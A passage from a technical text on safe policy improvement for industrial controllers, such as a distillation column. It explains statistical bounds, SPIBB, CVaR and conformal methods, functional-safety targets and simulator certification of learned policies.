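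Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation within the search set, again without using the test set. They divide the search set into as many as 20 parts, search for a policy using all but one, and score that policy on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and keep the α with the best average score.

They tried the method on mountain car with a δ of 0.05 and an estimate of the old policy's return as the baseline. With 50 trajectories, the exact bound never allowed a change of policy. Cross-validation reduced the number of trajectories that bound needed from the 900 mentioned earlier to 400. With 5,000 trajectories, the exact bound, Student's t and the bootstrap all led to an optimal policy.

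### Repeating the improvement

A plant that has safely replaced its controller can collect new logs and try to improve the controller again. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm for this *Daedalus*. In each round, it runs the approved policy with the highest estimated return, adds one-fifth of the new trajectories to the search set and the rest to the test set, and looks for a better policy. When it approves one, it empties the test set and starts collecting test data again.

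Each round wrongly approves a bad policy with probability at most δ, so the chance of at least one such mistake over k rounds can be as high as kδ. With a δ of 0.05, there is no useful guarantee for 20 rounds together. A plant that wants 95 percent confidence over all 20 could use a δ of 0.0025 in each, which needs about 1.8 times as much data per round with an exact bound and a fixed cap. If it doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can use half of its total δ for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. The confidence sequences described earlier don't solve this problem by themselves, because they allow repeated tests of one policy, whereas Daedalus tests a new one in each round.

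In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues fixed the baseline at the original policy's estimated performance. A later policy could therefore pass the test even if it was worse than the policy it replaced. The algorithm requires a new policy to have a higher estimated return, but it puts no confidence bound on that comparison.

Emptying the test set wastes data, so Thomas and colleagues also tested a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the old test data. These data influence which policy collects the next trajectories, and the search uses some of those trajectories to find the next candidate. The algorithm therefore tests the candidate partly on data that helped to produce it, so even with an exact bound, the guarantee strictly holds only until the policy first changes. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be much smaller than the amount by which the exact bound is usually too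 cautious.

Their results support this expectation. The earlier figure of 50 trajectories for the bootstrap comes from Daedalus2. In mountain car, its error rate was below 0.6 percent with every type of bound, compared with the permitted 5 percent. It made no errors on a small grid or in an advertising simulation, although the advertising test had only 10 runs. Daedalus2 also learned faster than a single round of improvement, because it collects data from better and better policies, which makes still better ones easier to evaluate. After 200 mountain car trajectories, its average return was between 0.70 and 0.86 with the two approximate bounds, while one round on a log of the same size reached about 0.6.

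The low error rates are weaker evidence about a plant whose engineers have tuned the old controller for years. The initial policies in these experiments left a lot of room for improvement, so many candidates really were better than the baseline and approving them could not be a mistake. When the baseline is already well tuned, more candidates are slightly worse than it, and those are the ones a test is most likely to pass by accident.

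Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, reuse test data much more heavily. Their method trains a policy on half of the log and uses the other half to compute the 2015 lower bound after every training step. If the bound is too low, the method makes the policy imitate successful logged choices more closely. They point out that the bound is valid only if the policy and the test data are independent, but the two are no longer independent after the first adjustment.

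In a film recommendation simulation with 500,000 records, their policies still almost always reached the required 95 percent of the old policy's value. The test half is used to set only one number, the strength of the imitation, so it probably gives the search less information than a direct comparison of thousands of policies would. Even so, the guarantee at the chosen δ is no longer proven. The policies also rarely recommended newly added films, about which the log had no direct evidence. The researchers propose deploying several times and gradually relaxing the caution as earlier deployments build up a safety margin.

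### Changing only well-documented decisions

Another approach limits the search itself to cautious changes and doesn't need a final test. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method, SPIBB, that changes the old policy only where the log contains enough examples. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the old policy, not the statistical bootstrap. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with exactly the old policy's probability. The algorithm gives the remaining probability in that state to whichever action meeting the threshold performs best in a model built from the log.

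Suppose the log contains 1,000 minutes when the column's level was high. Operators left the drain valve where it was in 700 of them, opened it one notch in 250 and opened it fully in 50. If N is 100, the new policy must still open the valve fully 5 percent of the time. The other 95 percent goes to whichever has the higher estimated value, leaving the valve alone or opening it one notch. If operators had never opened the valve, SPIBB would leave the policy unchanged.

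The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ (zeta) below the old policy's, where

ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) × √((2 / N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)) − predicted improvement.

V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, which must be below 1, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The predicted improvement is how much better the new policy performs in the learned model. If the predicted improvement exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the plant has a certified improvement.

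SPIBB avoids the long products of importance weights. With V fixed, the allowed loss grows only in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps matter. But SPIBB requires a manageable list of states and, like the state weights described earlier, assumes that each state contains all the information relevant to the column's future.

Laroche and colleagues ran their main test on a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy scored 0.6. They generated a log, trained a policy on it, and repeated this 100,000 times. Conventional learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst 1 percent of runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with large logs. This happened because some actions appeared only once or twice in the log, and the algorithm overestimated those that happened to turn out well. SPIBB's worst 1 percent of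 runs matched or beat the old policy, except when the threshold was low and the log had only ten trajectories.

The 2015 method was also nearly safe in this test, but Laroche and colleagues reported its results at its best-performing setting, a δ of 0.9. A plant operator who required a δ of 0.05 would have changed policies less often.

On randomly generated problems, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst runs when the old policy was close to optimal. Conventional learning was also safe when the old policy was poor, and it improved faster with small logs. SPIBB therefore seems well suited to replacing a proven industrial controller.

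These results don't come with a useful guarantee, though. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of about 5 to 20. For the 25-square grid, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 10 gives an allowed loss of about 180, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing the first term of ζ to 0.1 would take about 33 million logged examples of each action that the new policy may change. SPIBB is a sensible rule with good experimental results, but a plant that wants a usable bound should still test the resulting policy on separate data.

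Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower but not raise the probability of a poorly documented action. It usually performed better and was safer in most experiments, but has no guarantee. For a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, they replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contained. Over 300 runs, conventional deep learning produced policies that performed worse on average than the old one. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB improved both average performance and performance in the worst 10 percent of runs.

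*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a gradual one. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for both versions when engineers have to estimate the old policy's probabilities from the log, as they would at Yokkaichi. These bounds apply only when the states and actions are few enough to list.

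*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) shows how to reduce the data needed by pooling counts. If engineers know that a valve sticks with the same probability at every liquid level, they can count 10 examples at each of 20 levels as 200 examples, even if they don't know the probability. In tests with 1,024 repetitions per task, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in two tasks. In some tasks, ruling out actions that would never be optimal, whatever the probabilities were, also saved a similar amount of data.

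A drawback of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many decisions. In three of the five tasks, the worst runs fell below the old policy's performance, and the drops were more severe with pooling. Engelen and colleagues note that these losses were within the allowed ζ, but that is little reassurance, because ζ was about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the losses in the task where they tried it.

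The most recent extension adds a *shield*, which blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds one from the log and a list of safe and unsafe states. The shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

### Leaving doubtful cases to the old policy

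SPIBB decides where to keep the old policy by counting examples. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses disagreement between good policies, for single yes-or-no decisions such as whether to treat a patient. Its algorithm uses half of the search data to find the policy with the highest estimated value, along with all the policies whose estimates are too close to that value to tell apart. Where one of these disagrees with the top policy, the algorithm can abstain, which leaves the decision to the old policy. It uses the other half of the search data to choose where to abstain.

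Abstaining makes the final test easier to pass because patients whom both policies would treat the same way have the same results under either, so they add no noise to the estimated difference. Suppose a new policy would change the treatment of half the patients, but nearly all of the benefit comes from a tenth of all patients. A policy that changes treatment only for that tenth keeps most of the improvement, and if each changed decision is equally noisy, the standard error is smaller by a factor of about 2.2.

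A setting called the abstention bonus controls how readily the algorithm abstains. Sawarni and colleagues try five values, which gives up to five candidate policies, and test each on separate data at δ/5, a Bonferroni correction. They return the first one whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. The correction is valid because the test data play no part in creating the candidates.

They compared this abstaining method with two versions of the 2015 method, one with an exact bound and one with Student's t, and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimate. All used a δ of 0.05. Over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the abstaining method wrongly approved a policy no more than 5 percent of the time. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler method did better. With 1,000 records or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often, and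 the policies it approved had the largest average gains.

The comparison with the exact version is somewhat unfair, because Sawarni and colleagues' bound uses a normal approximation. Abstention also beat the version with Student's t, which is a fairer comparison. The experiments had only one decision per record and known action probabilities, so they don't show how the method would perform over a 480-minute shift.

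### Stock-ordering rules from a language model

Inventory rules are easier to evaluate from logged data than most control policies, because a shop's orders usually have little effect on what its customers want to buy. A manager can replay any ordering rule on past demand and calculate what it would have cost, without importance weights. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such replays to screen rules that a language model writes as short programs. The model receives the results of its earlier rules before it writes another.

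The manager names a trusted ordering rule as the reference. A new rule qualifies only if the lower bound on its savings over the reference is at least ξ (xi), an allowance for how much future demand may differ from the past. If nothing else qualifies, the reference rule stays in use. To cover all the comparisons in one search, Huang and colleagues subtract the margin

B × √(2 × ln(2M / δ) / m),

where B limits the size of the savings or loss in any replay, M is the maximum number of comparisons and m is the number of replays. With five classical rules, the rule now in use and 60 rounds of search, M is 125. For a δ of 0.05, this requires about 2.3 times as many replays as a single comparison would.

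This correction has the weakness described at the start of the section. The language model writes each rule after seeing how earlier ones scored on the same sales history, so counting 125 comparisons doesn't cover all the rules it might have written. Huang and colleagues assume their margins stay valid under such a search. They show that this holds under certain conditions on how the replays are sampled, but reusing one history in every round does not obviously meet those conditions. A retailer could avoid the assumption by reserving some demand data for one final test and not using it in the search.

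The margin is also large when the history is short. With 30-day replays, a year of demand provides only 12 that don't overlap. The margin is then bigger than B, so no rule could qualify. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues instead used a practical adjustment for small samples.

They compared the final rules with the best of the five classical ones over the next 30 days, which the search had not used. The new rule was cheaper in 25 of 30 synthetic cases and in 20 of 30 cases based on real retail sales. In those cases, it cut costs by an average of 16 percent on the synthetic data and 9 percent on the retail data. For the retail cases, the researchers had to estimate demand on days when a product might have run out, because sales records don't show what customers would have bought if it had been in stock.

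The new rule can lose in this experiment without violating its guarantee. The certificate compares the rule's expected cost with the reference's, while the experiment compared its actual cost over one month with that of the best classical rule. These success rates are good evidence that the search finds useful rules, but they don't measure how often it certifies a bad one.

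## Guarding against rare bad outcomes as well as a bad average

A correct lower bound on average return can still lead operators to approve the wrong policy, because the average may be the wrong quantity to bound. Suppose policy A earns 0.8 on every shift. Policy B earns 0.9 on 99 percent of shifts and 0 on the other 1 percent, when it ruins everything the column produces. B's expected return is 0.891, so with enough data any valid method would certify that B has the higher average. But at three shifts a day, B would ruin the output of about 11 shifts a year.

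| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.80 | 0.891 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 percent quantile | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| CVaR, worst 5 percent | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CVaR, worst 1 percent | 0.80 | 0 |

The 5 percent quantile is the return that separates the worst 5 percent of shifts from the rest. It misses B's failures because they occur in fewer than 5 percent of shifts. CVaR includes them because it averages everything in the tail. B's worst 5 percent consists of the 1 percent of shifts that earn 0 and another 4 percent that earn 0.9, so its CVaR is 0.72. Besbes and Rieger (2026) explain in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* that when many outcomes are tied at the cutoff, CVaR includes only enough of them to fill the tail. B still looks better than A for any tail larger than 9 percent, so a plant that uses CVaR has to decide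 how small a fraction of its shifts it is worried about.

### Bounds on the variance

The variance of the returns measures how much a policy's results differ from shift to shift. An engineer can't estimate it by taking the variance of the importance-weighted returns, because the weights correct the average but add variation of their own. In the earlier valve example, the new policy earns 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, so its returns have a variance of 0.038. The weighted returns in the log are 2.7 and 0.25, and their variance is 0.96, about 25 times the true value.

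Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, start instead from the formula

variance = average of G² − (average of G)².

The variance of a policy's return is the expected squared return minus the square of the expected return. An analyst can estimate the first term without bias by multiplying each squared return in the log by its importance weight once and averaging the results. Squaring a single weighted average to estimate the second term would introduce squared weights and bias the result, so the analyst instead estimates the average separately on each half of the log and multiplies the two estimates. The resulting variance estimate is unbiased, although an unlucky log can make it negative.

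To bound the variance from above, they subtract a lower bound on the second term from an upper bound on the first, with δ split between the two. Small uncertainties in the terms become large relative to their difference. In the valve example, the true terms are 0.586 and 0.548, so the true variance is 0.038. If the engineer can show only that the first term is at most 0.62 and that the average return is at least 0.70, the bound on the variance is 0.62 − 0.70² = 0.13, more than three times the true value.

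Variance can also be a misleading measure of danger. A policy that earns 0.80 on half its shifts and 0.98 on the other half has about the same average and standard deviation as B, but it never does worse than A.

### A band around the whole distribution

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) estimates the entire distribution of returns and calculates the other quantities from it. Let F(v) be the probability that the new policy earns v or less. The estimate of F(v) is the total weight of the logged trajectories that earned v or less, divided by n. In the valve example, the 80 "hold" decisions each have a weight of 0.5 and a return of 0.5, so the estimate of F(0.5) is 40/100 = 0.4, which is the new policy's probability of holding.

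For any single v, this estimate is an average of weighted values, so an engineer can bound it with the methods for averages, including the 2015 capping bound. Chandak and colleagues choose several values of v, compute limits on F at each, and divide δ among them. Because F never decreases, these limits also bound it between the chosen values. For example, if at most 2 percent of shifts earn 0.3 or less, at most 2 percent earn 0.2 or less. The limits form a *confidence band*, which contains the whole curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

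To turn the band into a lower bound on CVaR, the engineer finds the worst distribution that fits inside it. Suppose the band shows that at most 2 percent of shifts earn 0.3 or less, and at most 10 percent earn 0.6 or less. In the worst case, 2 percent of shifts earn 0, another 8 percent earn barely more than 0.3, and the rest earn barely more than 0.6. The worst 10 percent then average

(0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.3) / 0.10 = 0.24,

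which is the lower bound on CVaR for that tail. The same worst case gives a lower bound of 0.18 for the worst 5 percent and 0.564 for the overall average. All of these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the plant can look at as many tails as it likes without dividing δ again.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid world. Although a single band provides all the bounds at once, its bound on the average was competitive with the 2015 bound, and its bound on the variance often needed about a tenth as much data as the earlier specialized one. Bounds on variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Bootstrapped versions were much tighter but have no guarantee. The method uses importance weights, so it also has trouble when action probabilities are unknown, overlap is missing or trajectories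 are long.

The band can also allow for changes in the plant since the logs were made. If these changes may have moved F by up to some amount at every point, the engineer widens the band by that amount. Allowing for a change that affects one work shift in a hundred lowers the bound on the average by at most 0.01, but it reduces the bound for the worst 1 percent to zero.

### Why the tail needs more data

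If the upper edge of the band is 2 percentage points above the true curve for both A and B, the engineer must allow for an extra 2 percent of shifts that earn nothing.

| Lower bound on | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| CVaR, worst 5 percent | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| CVaR, worst 1 percent | 0 | 0 |

The bounds on the average are close to the true values, but the bounds on the worst 1 percent can't distinguish a policy that never fails from one that fails 11 times a year. Even this band would require data from about 3,700 shifts run by the new policy itself, based on the standard inequality for a band of constant width.

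Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, state the general rule. If the estimate of F is off by at most ε everywhere, the average return is off by at most ε, and CVaR over the worst fraction α of episodes is off by at most ε/α. For logs of single decisions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ 4W × ln(4/δ) / n + 2√(2 × E[w²] × ln(4/δ) / n),

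where W is the largest possible weight. In the valve example, W is 3 and the average squared weight is 2, so 10,000 logged decisions give an ε of about 0.089 when δ is 0.05. The possible error for the worst 10 percent is then 0.89, which is almost the whole scale. To bring the error for the worst 1 percent down to 0.1, the plant would need about 70 million decisions.

These figures are worst cases. A doubly robust version of the estimate also uses a model's predictions. On one of two test datasets, where those predictions were good, it reached the same error in F with about a tenth as much data. On the other, it did worse than the original estimate until the log was large enough to train a good model. The proven bound for this version is looser than the one above, so it doesn't yet help a plant that wants a guarantee.

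An engineer who cares about only one tail can also bound its CVaR directly. For costs between 0 and 1, David Brown's 2007 inequality, as written out in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), adds a margin of √(5 × ln(3/δ) / (αn)) to the estimated CVaR to guard against underestimating it. With data from the new policy itself, a margin of 0.1 takes about 20,000 episodes for the worst 10 percent and 205,000 for the worst 1 percent. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives bounds that were tighter in most of its tests. Anyone implementing these formulas should check which tail they refer to, because the worst outcomes are the highest costs but the lowest returns. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a definition in the 2019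 paper that averaged the wrong tail, though the later formulas were unaffected.

A plant that can test parts of its process separately may need fewer trials. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) run a small pilot study to estimate how much the uncertainty about each part affects CVaR, then concentrate further tests on the parts whose uncertainty affects it most. The method requires new data, so it can supplement a log but not replace one.

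All these bounds apply to one fixed policy, but each plant an insurer covers may train its own policy on its own log. Suppose half of the logs lead to a policy that earns 0.55 on each of its worst 2 percent of shifts, and the other half lead to one that earns 0.70. The average of the two policies' CVaRs for the worst 1 percent is 0.625. But if the insurer pools the shifts from all plants, the worst 1 percent all come from the plants with the worse policy and average 0.55. Besbes and Rieger call this difference, here 0.075, a *sample-risk premium*. In their numerical examples of simpler decisions, such as how much stock to order, it accounted for 74 to 97 percent of the gap between a data-driven policy and one chosen knowing the true distribution.

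### Predicting the return of the next episode

A shift supervisor may care more about tonight's shift than about the long-run average, and would then need an interval for a single future return rather than one for the average. Suppose a policy's returns follow a bell curve with an average of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After 10,000 live shifts, the 95 percent interval for the average is 0.738 to 0.742, and it keeps shrinking as data accumulate. The 95 percent interval for the next shift is 0.54 to 0.94, and more data won't make it much narrower, because feed and weather will still vary.

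*Conformal prediction* produces such intervals without assuming that returns follow a bell curve. Suppose the new policy has run for 19 shifts under stable conditions. The next shift's return is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the lowest of the first 19 returns is a limit that the next one has at most a 5 percent chance of falling below.

With logs from an old policy, the ranks are no longer equally likely. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) gives each logged return a probability proportional to the average importance weight of trajectories with the same starting state and return. The future episode also gets a share of the probability, and the method treats that episode's return as if it could be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the weights of 1,000 logged shifts add up to 1,000 and a return of 0 would have a weight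 of 60. The future shift's share is then 60/1,060, or 5.7 percent, so a 95 percent interval can't exclude a return of 0.

The coverage is guaranteed if the weights are exact. If an engineer has to estimate the weights, the guaranteed coverage falls by half of their average absolute error. With an average error of 0.2, a nominal 90 percent interval is only guaranteed to contain 80 percent of future returns.

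Foffano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inventory with 20 or 40 ordering decisions per episode. The old policy acted at random 40 percent of the time and otherwise made the best choice, while the new policies acted at random 15 to 65 percent of the time. An earlier conformal method centered its intervals on the old policy's returns, so the intervals had to be very wide when the policies differed. The new version shifted the intervals toward the new policy's returns, so they could be shorter. It also had better coverage than a bootstrap method, which at 40 decisions reached the 90 percent target only when the two policies were nearly the same.

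Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, extended the approach to tasks that go on indefinitely. They take the first k logged rewards and fill in the rest with a random draw from a learned model of future returns. The importance weight then needs only k action ratios instead of hundreds. With a larger k, the method relies less on the model, but the weights vary more. In simulations with k between 1 and 5, coverage was close to the 90 percent target, while intervals taken directly from the learned model contained too few of the true returns.

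The guarantee is weaker here because it holds only as the data grows without limit, and errors in the weights and the model reduce the coverage. The loss due to model error shrinks in proportion to √(γ^k), where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of logged steps. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in the first two simulations, five logged steps cut this loss by 43 percent. With a discount factor of 0.999, which would suit a process with a decision every minute, they would cut it by only 0.25 percent. The old and new policies in these tests were also similar, and in one task the ratio of their probabilities for any single action never exceeded 1.5.

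Neither method would protect a plant from policy B. B earns 0.9 on 99 percent of shifts, so an interval that contains only 0.9 has more than 95 percent coverage. Prediction intervals are useful for planning production, but they allow a certain share of misses and don't limit how bad those misses are.

### Adjusting a policy to a limit on risk

The methods so far evaluate a policy that somebody has already chosen. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead start with a policy known to be safe and work out how far a new one may depart from it. The user names a harmful event and the highest acceptable probability of it, r. The method then caps the new policy's action probabilities at β times those of the safe policy and rescales them to add up to 1:

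π_β(a|s) ∝ min(π_new(a|s), β × π_safe(a|s)).

In the valve example, the safe policy opens the drain with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.6. When β is 0.5, the capped policy is identical to the safe one. It opens the drain with probability 0.33 when β is 1, 0.5 when β is 2, and 0.6 when β is 3, where the cap no longer has an effect.

To choose β, the method starts with the safest value and raises it in steps. At each step, it uses the safe policy's log to compute a weighted estimate of how often the capped policy would cause harm, then adds an allowance for one unseen case in which harm occurs. It stops before the total exceeds the limit r. Even if the log contains no harm and the policy doesn't change, the allowance is 1/(n + 1) for n records, so the method can't certify a limit of 1 in 1,000 with fewer than 999 records.

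For an event that either happens or doesn't, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected risk ≤ r + max(r, 1 − r) × s,

where s measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record in the log were replaced. This extra term is minor when r is large. When r is 1 percent, an s of only 0.01 almost doubles the limit. The proof also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

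In these experiments, the method kept risk near the chosen limits, but the limits were high by industrial standards. One set of tests, on choosing training data, allowed a 20 percent risk of breaking a constraint. In another, a language model designed sequences for a task resembling protein engineering, and more than 80 percent of its proposals were infeasible without risk control. Limits above 60 percent slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts. An infeasible sequence wastes one experiment, which is much less serious than overfilling a tower.

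The guarantee also limits only the average risk across all the logs the plant might have recorded. With r at 5 percent, a method could meet it by picking a harmless policy for 95 logs out of 100 and, for the other five, a policy that always causes harm. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only on average.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They aim to keep the probability of choosing a policy whose risk exceeds r to at most δ, a goal with the same form as the definition of a Seldonian algorithm. They estimate the risk of every policy on a finite list, then use random simulations to find a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate on the list. Only policies whose estimated risk plus this margin is below r are eligible. If there are none, a known safe policy stays in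 use.

The method was tested on tasks that included cancer diagnosis and choosing stocks, with limits of 4 and 10 percent and a δ of 0.1. It met the limits at least as often as δ requires and had lower risk than the methods it was compared with. But the proof holds only as the number of rounds of data collection goes to infinity, so the method is semi-safe in the terms used earlier. A plant with a few hundred records of one column gets no exact guarantee from it. The tests also involved single decisions rather than long trajectories.

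### How many hours without a failure are enough

For the rarest and worst events, a simple calculation shows how much evidence is necessary. Suppose a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which for large n is

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, a plant that has run 1,000 shifts without an accident can say with 95 percent confidence only that accidents happen on fewer than 0.3 percent of shifts, or about three a year. To show a rate below one in a million hours, it needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one column. One failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

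A good controller can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is a tenth of the target, it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours.

The rule can give a much tighter CVaR bound than a band of constant width. Suppose the plant chooses a threshold of 0.8 in advance, and policy A never earns less than that in 3,000 shifts. The plant can then conclude that at most 0.1 percent of the policy's shifts earn less than 0.8, which gives a lower bound of 0.72 on the average of the worst 1 percent. A band of constant width would need about 1.5 million shifts to give the same bound.

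The old policy's logs are weaker evidence about the new policy's failure rate than about the old one's. If no trajectory's weight can exceed W, the new policy can fail at most W times as often as the old one. Suppose operators have run a column for 20 years, or 21,900 shifts, without an accident. With 95 percent confidence, their accident rate is below 1 in 7,300 shifts. For a new policy with weights of up to 50, the upper bound is 50 times higher, at 1 in 146 shifts, or seven or eight accidents a year.

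Functional safety standards set targets far below these limits. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard, covers electronic systems with a safety function, such as closing a feed valve when a vessel is about to overfill. It defines four *safety integrity levels*. Each level limits dangerous failures per hour for a function that operates continuously or more than once a year, and the average probability of failure when needed for a function that operates less often.

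| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one column | Failures when needed, fewer than | Successful demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

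The hours and demands in the table come from the rule of three, not from the standard. Manufacturers calculate a device's hardware failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, rather than waiting 34,000 years to certify it. They use duplicate parts and regular tests to lower that rate. For design and software errors, which don't occur at random, the standard prescribes how to develop and check the system. A learned policy's mistakes belong with these errors, because the same policy will make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. The frequency of those mistakes can't be calculated from the failure rates of parts.

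The standard also bars a plant from claiming a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years, for a controller that it hasn't built as a safety system. A learned policy that saves steam would normally be in this category. Demonstrating even that rate would take 34 years of failure-free operation.

A company with 200 identical columns could collect 3 million hours of data in less than two years, but the data would be informative only about the conditions that occurred during that time.

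### Which hazards logged data can reveal

Logs are most useful for problems that are fairly common and leave a record, such as off-specification product or a high liquid level. An engineer can score each logged shift 1 if it was good and 0 if it was bad, compute a lower bound on the new policy's share of good shifts, and subtract it from 1 to get an upper limit on the share of bad shifts. Starting from the good shifts is important because missing overlap can make either estimated share too low. Underestimating the share of bad shifts is dangerous, but underestimating the share of good shifts only makes the limit on bad shifts more cautious.

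When an accident is too rare to appear in the logs, the plant may be able to bound how often an earlier step occurs. At Texas City, operators filled the tower for hours before liquid escaped and its vapor exploded, and high levels are much more common than explosions. Suppose the logs show that a new policy will let the level exceed 90 percent on at most 1 percent of shifts, and tests show that a separate shutdown device fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the level will rise unchecked on at most 1 in 100,000 shifts, or about once in 91 years. Only the 1 percent bound comes from the logs, and the calculation fails if the policy and the device rely on the same faulty level sensor.

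Some hazards cannot be estimated from logs. Records of ordinary shifts contain no evidence about restarts, broken sensors or a new feed, and a policy can behave very differently in those conditions than in the logged ones. Damage that takes longer to appear than one trajectory lasts cannot be estimated from them either. A policy that moves the valves ten times as often as the operators did may wear the valves out in three years, but an eight-hour record would show only a steady level and a lower steam bill.

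## Simulator tests, supervised trials and independent safety systems

Engineers can easily simulate many hazards that never appear in the logs. They can break a sensor, restart the column or change its feed a thousand times without disrupting butadiene production. The companies that have publicly described their industrial deployments relied on such tests, then on supervised trials, and on safety equipment that works whatever the policy does.

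### Testing a vendor's sealed policy

A vendor may protect its trade secrets by supplying a policy that the buyer can only query, for example by sending in sensor readings and getting back valve settings. *CORE-RL* tests such a policy by running it in a simulator against the buyer's requirements. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or if its total unsafe behavior exceeds a limit set by the buyer. Checking only whether the policy reaches its goal can miss unsafe behavior. In one test, a policy for a simulated four-legged robot completed its task in more than 98 percent of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8 percent of them.

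From k failures in N episodes, the method calculates an upper limit on the true failure rate. This Clopper–Pearson limit, which dates from 1934, is the rate p at which

Pr(k or fewer failures in N episodes) = δ.

The limit requires no importance weights, because the new policy itself runs in the simulator, and no normal approximation, because the number of failures in independent episodes is exactly binomial. If no episode fails, the formula reduces to p = 1 − δ^(1/N). The table shows how many episodes a buyer needs to certify a failure rate of at most 5 percent when δ is 0.1.

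| Failures observed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

*CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. That would break the guarantee, because the limit assumes that the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance. If a tester passes a policy after 45 episodes with no failures, after 77 with one, or after 105 with two, a policy that fails exactly 5 percent of the time would pass with a probability of about 18 percent instead of 10 percent. A tester who wants to check the results repeatedly needs a confidence sequence.

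The researchers trained 12 policies, using four algorithms on each of three simulated robots, and ran 10,000 episodes per test. Only two of the 12 passed in undisturbed conditions at the 5 percent threshold. The researchers then tested nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise levels, with a Bonferroni correction so that all nine limits hold simultaneously. The combinations at which a policy passes form its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the buyer may use it. One policy, which steered a robot to a goal, failed in about 3 percent of episodes when the actuator noise was 10 percent of the actuators' range. It failed in 39 percent when the sensor noise was 5 percent of the sensors' range, which matters to a buyer with old level sensors.

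The result also depends heavily on how the buyer defines failure. For the best four-legged robot policy under small disturbances, the average upper limit on the failure rate was 3 percent with a safety budget of 100 and 80 percent with a budget of 25. The buyer therefore has to fix the budget, like the baseline and δ, before seeing the results.

### Deploy, do not deploy or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* starts from a written *deployment contract* with four parts: the mix of operating conditions that the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure probability, the error level α of the certificate, and the fallback controller. In its experiments, 70 percent of the conditions were ordinary and 30 percent were stressful, with sensor noise, delays or drift. A policy counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5 percent of the conditions overall, and α was 10 percent.

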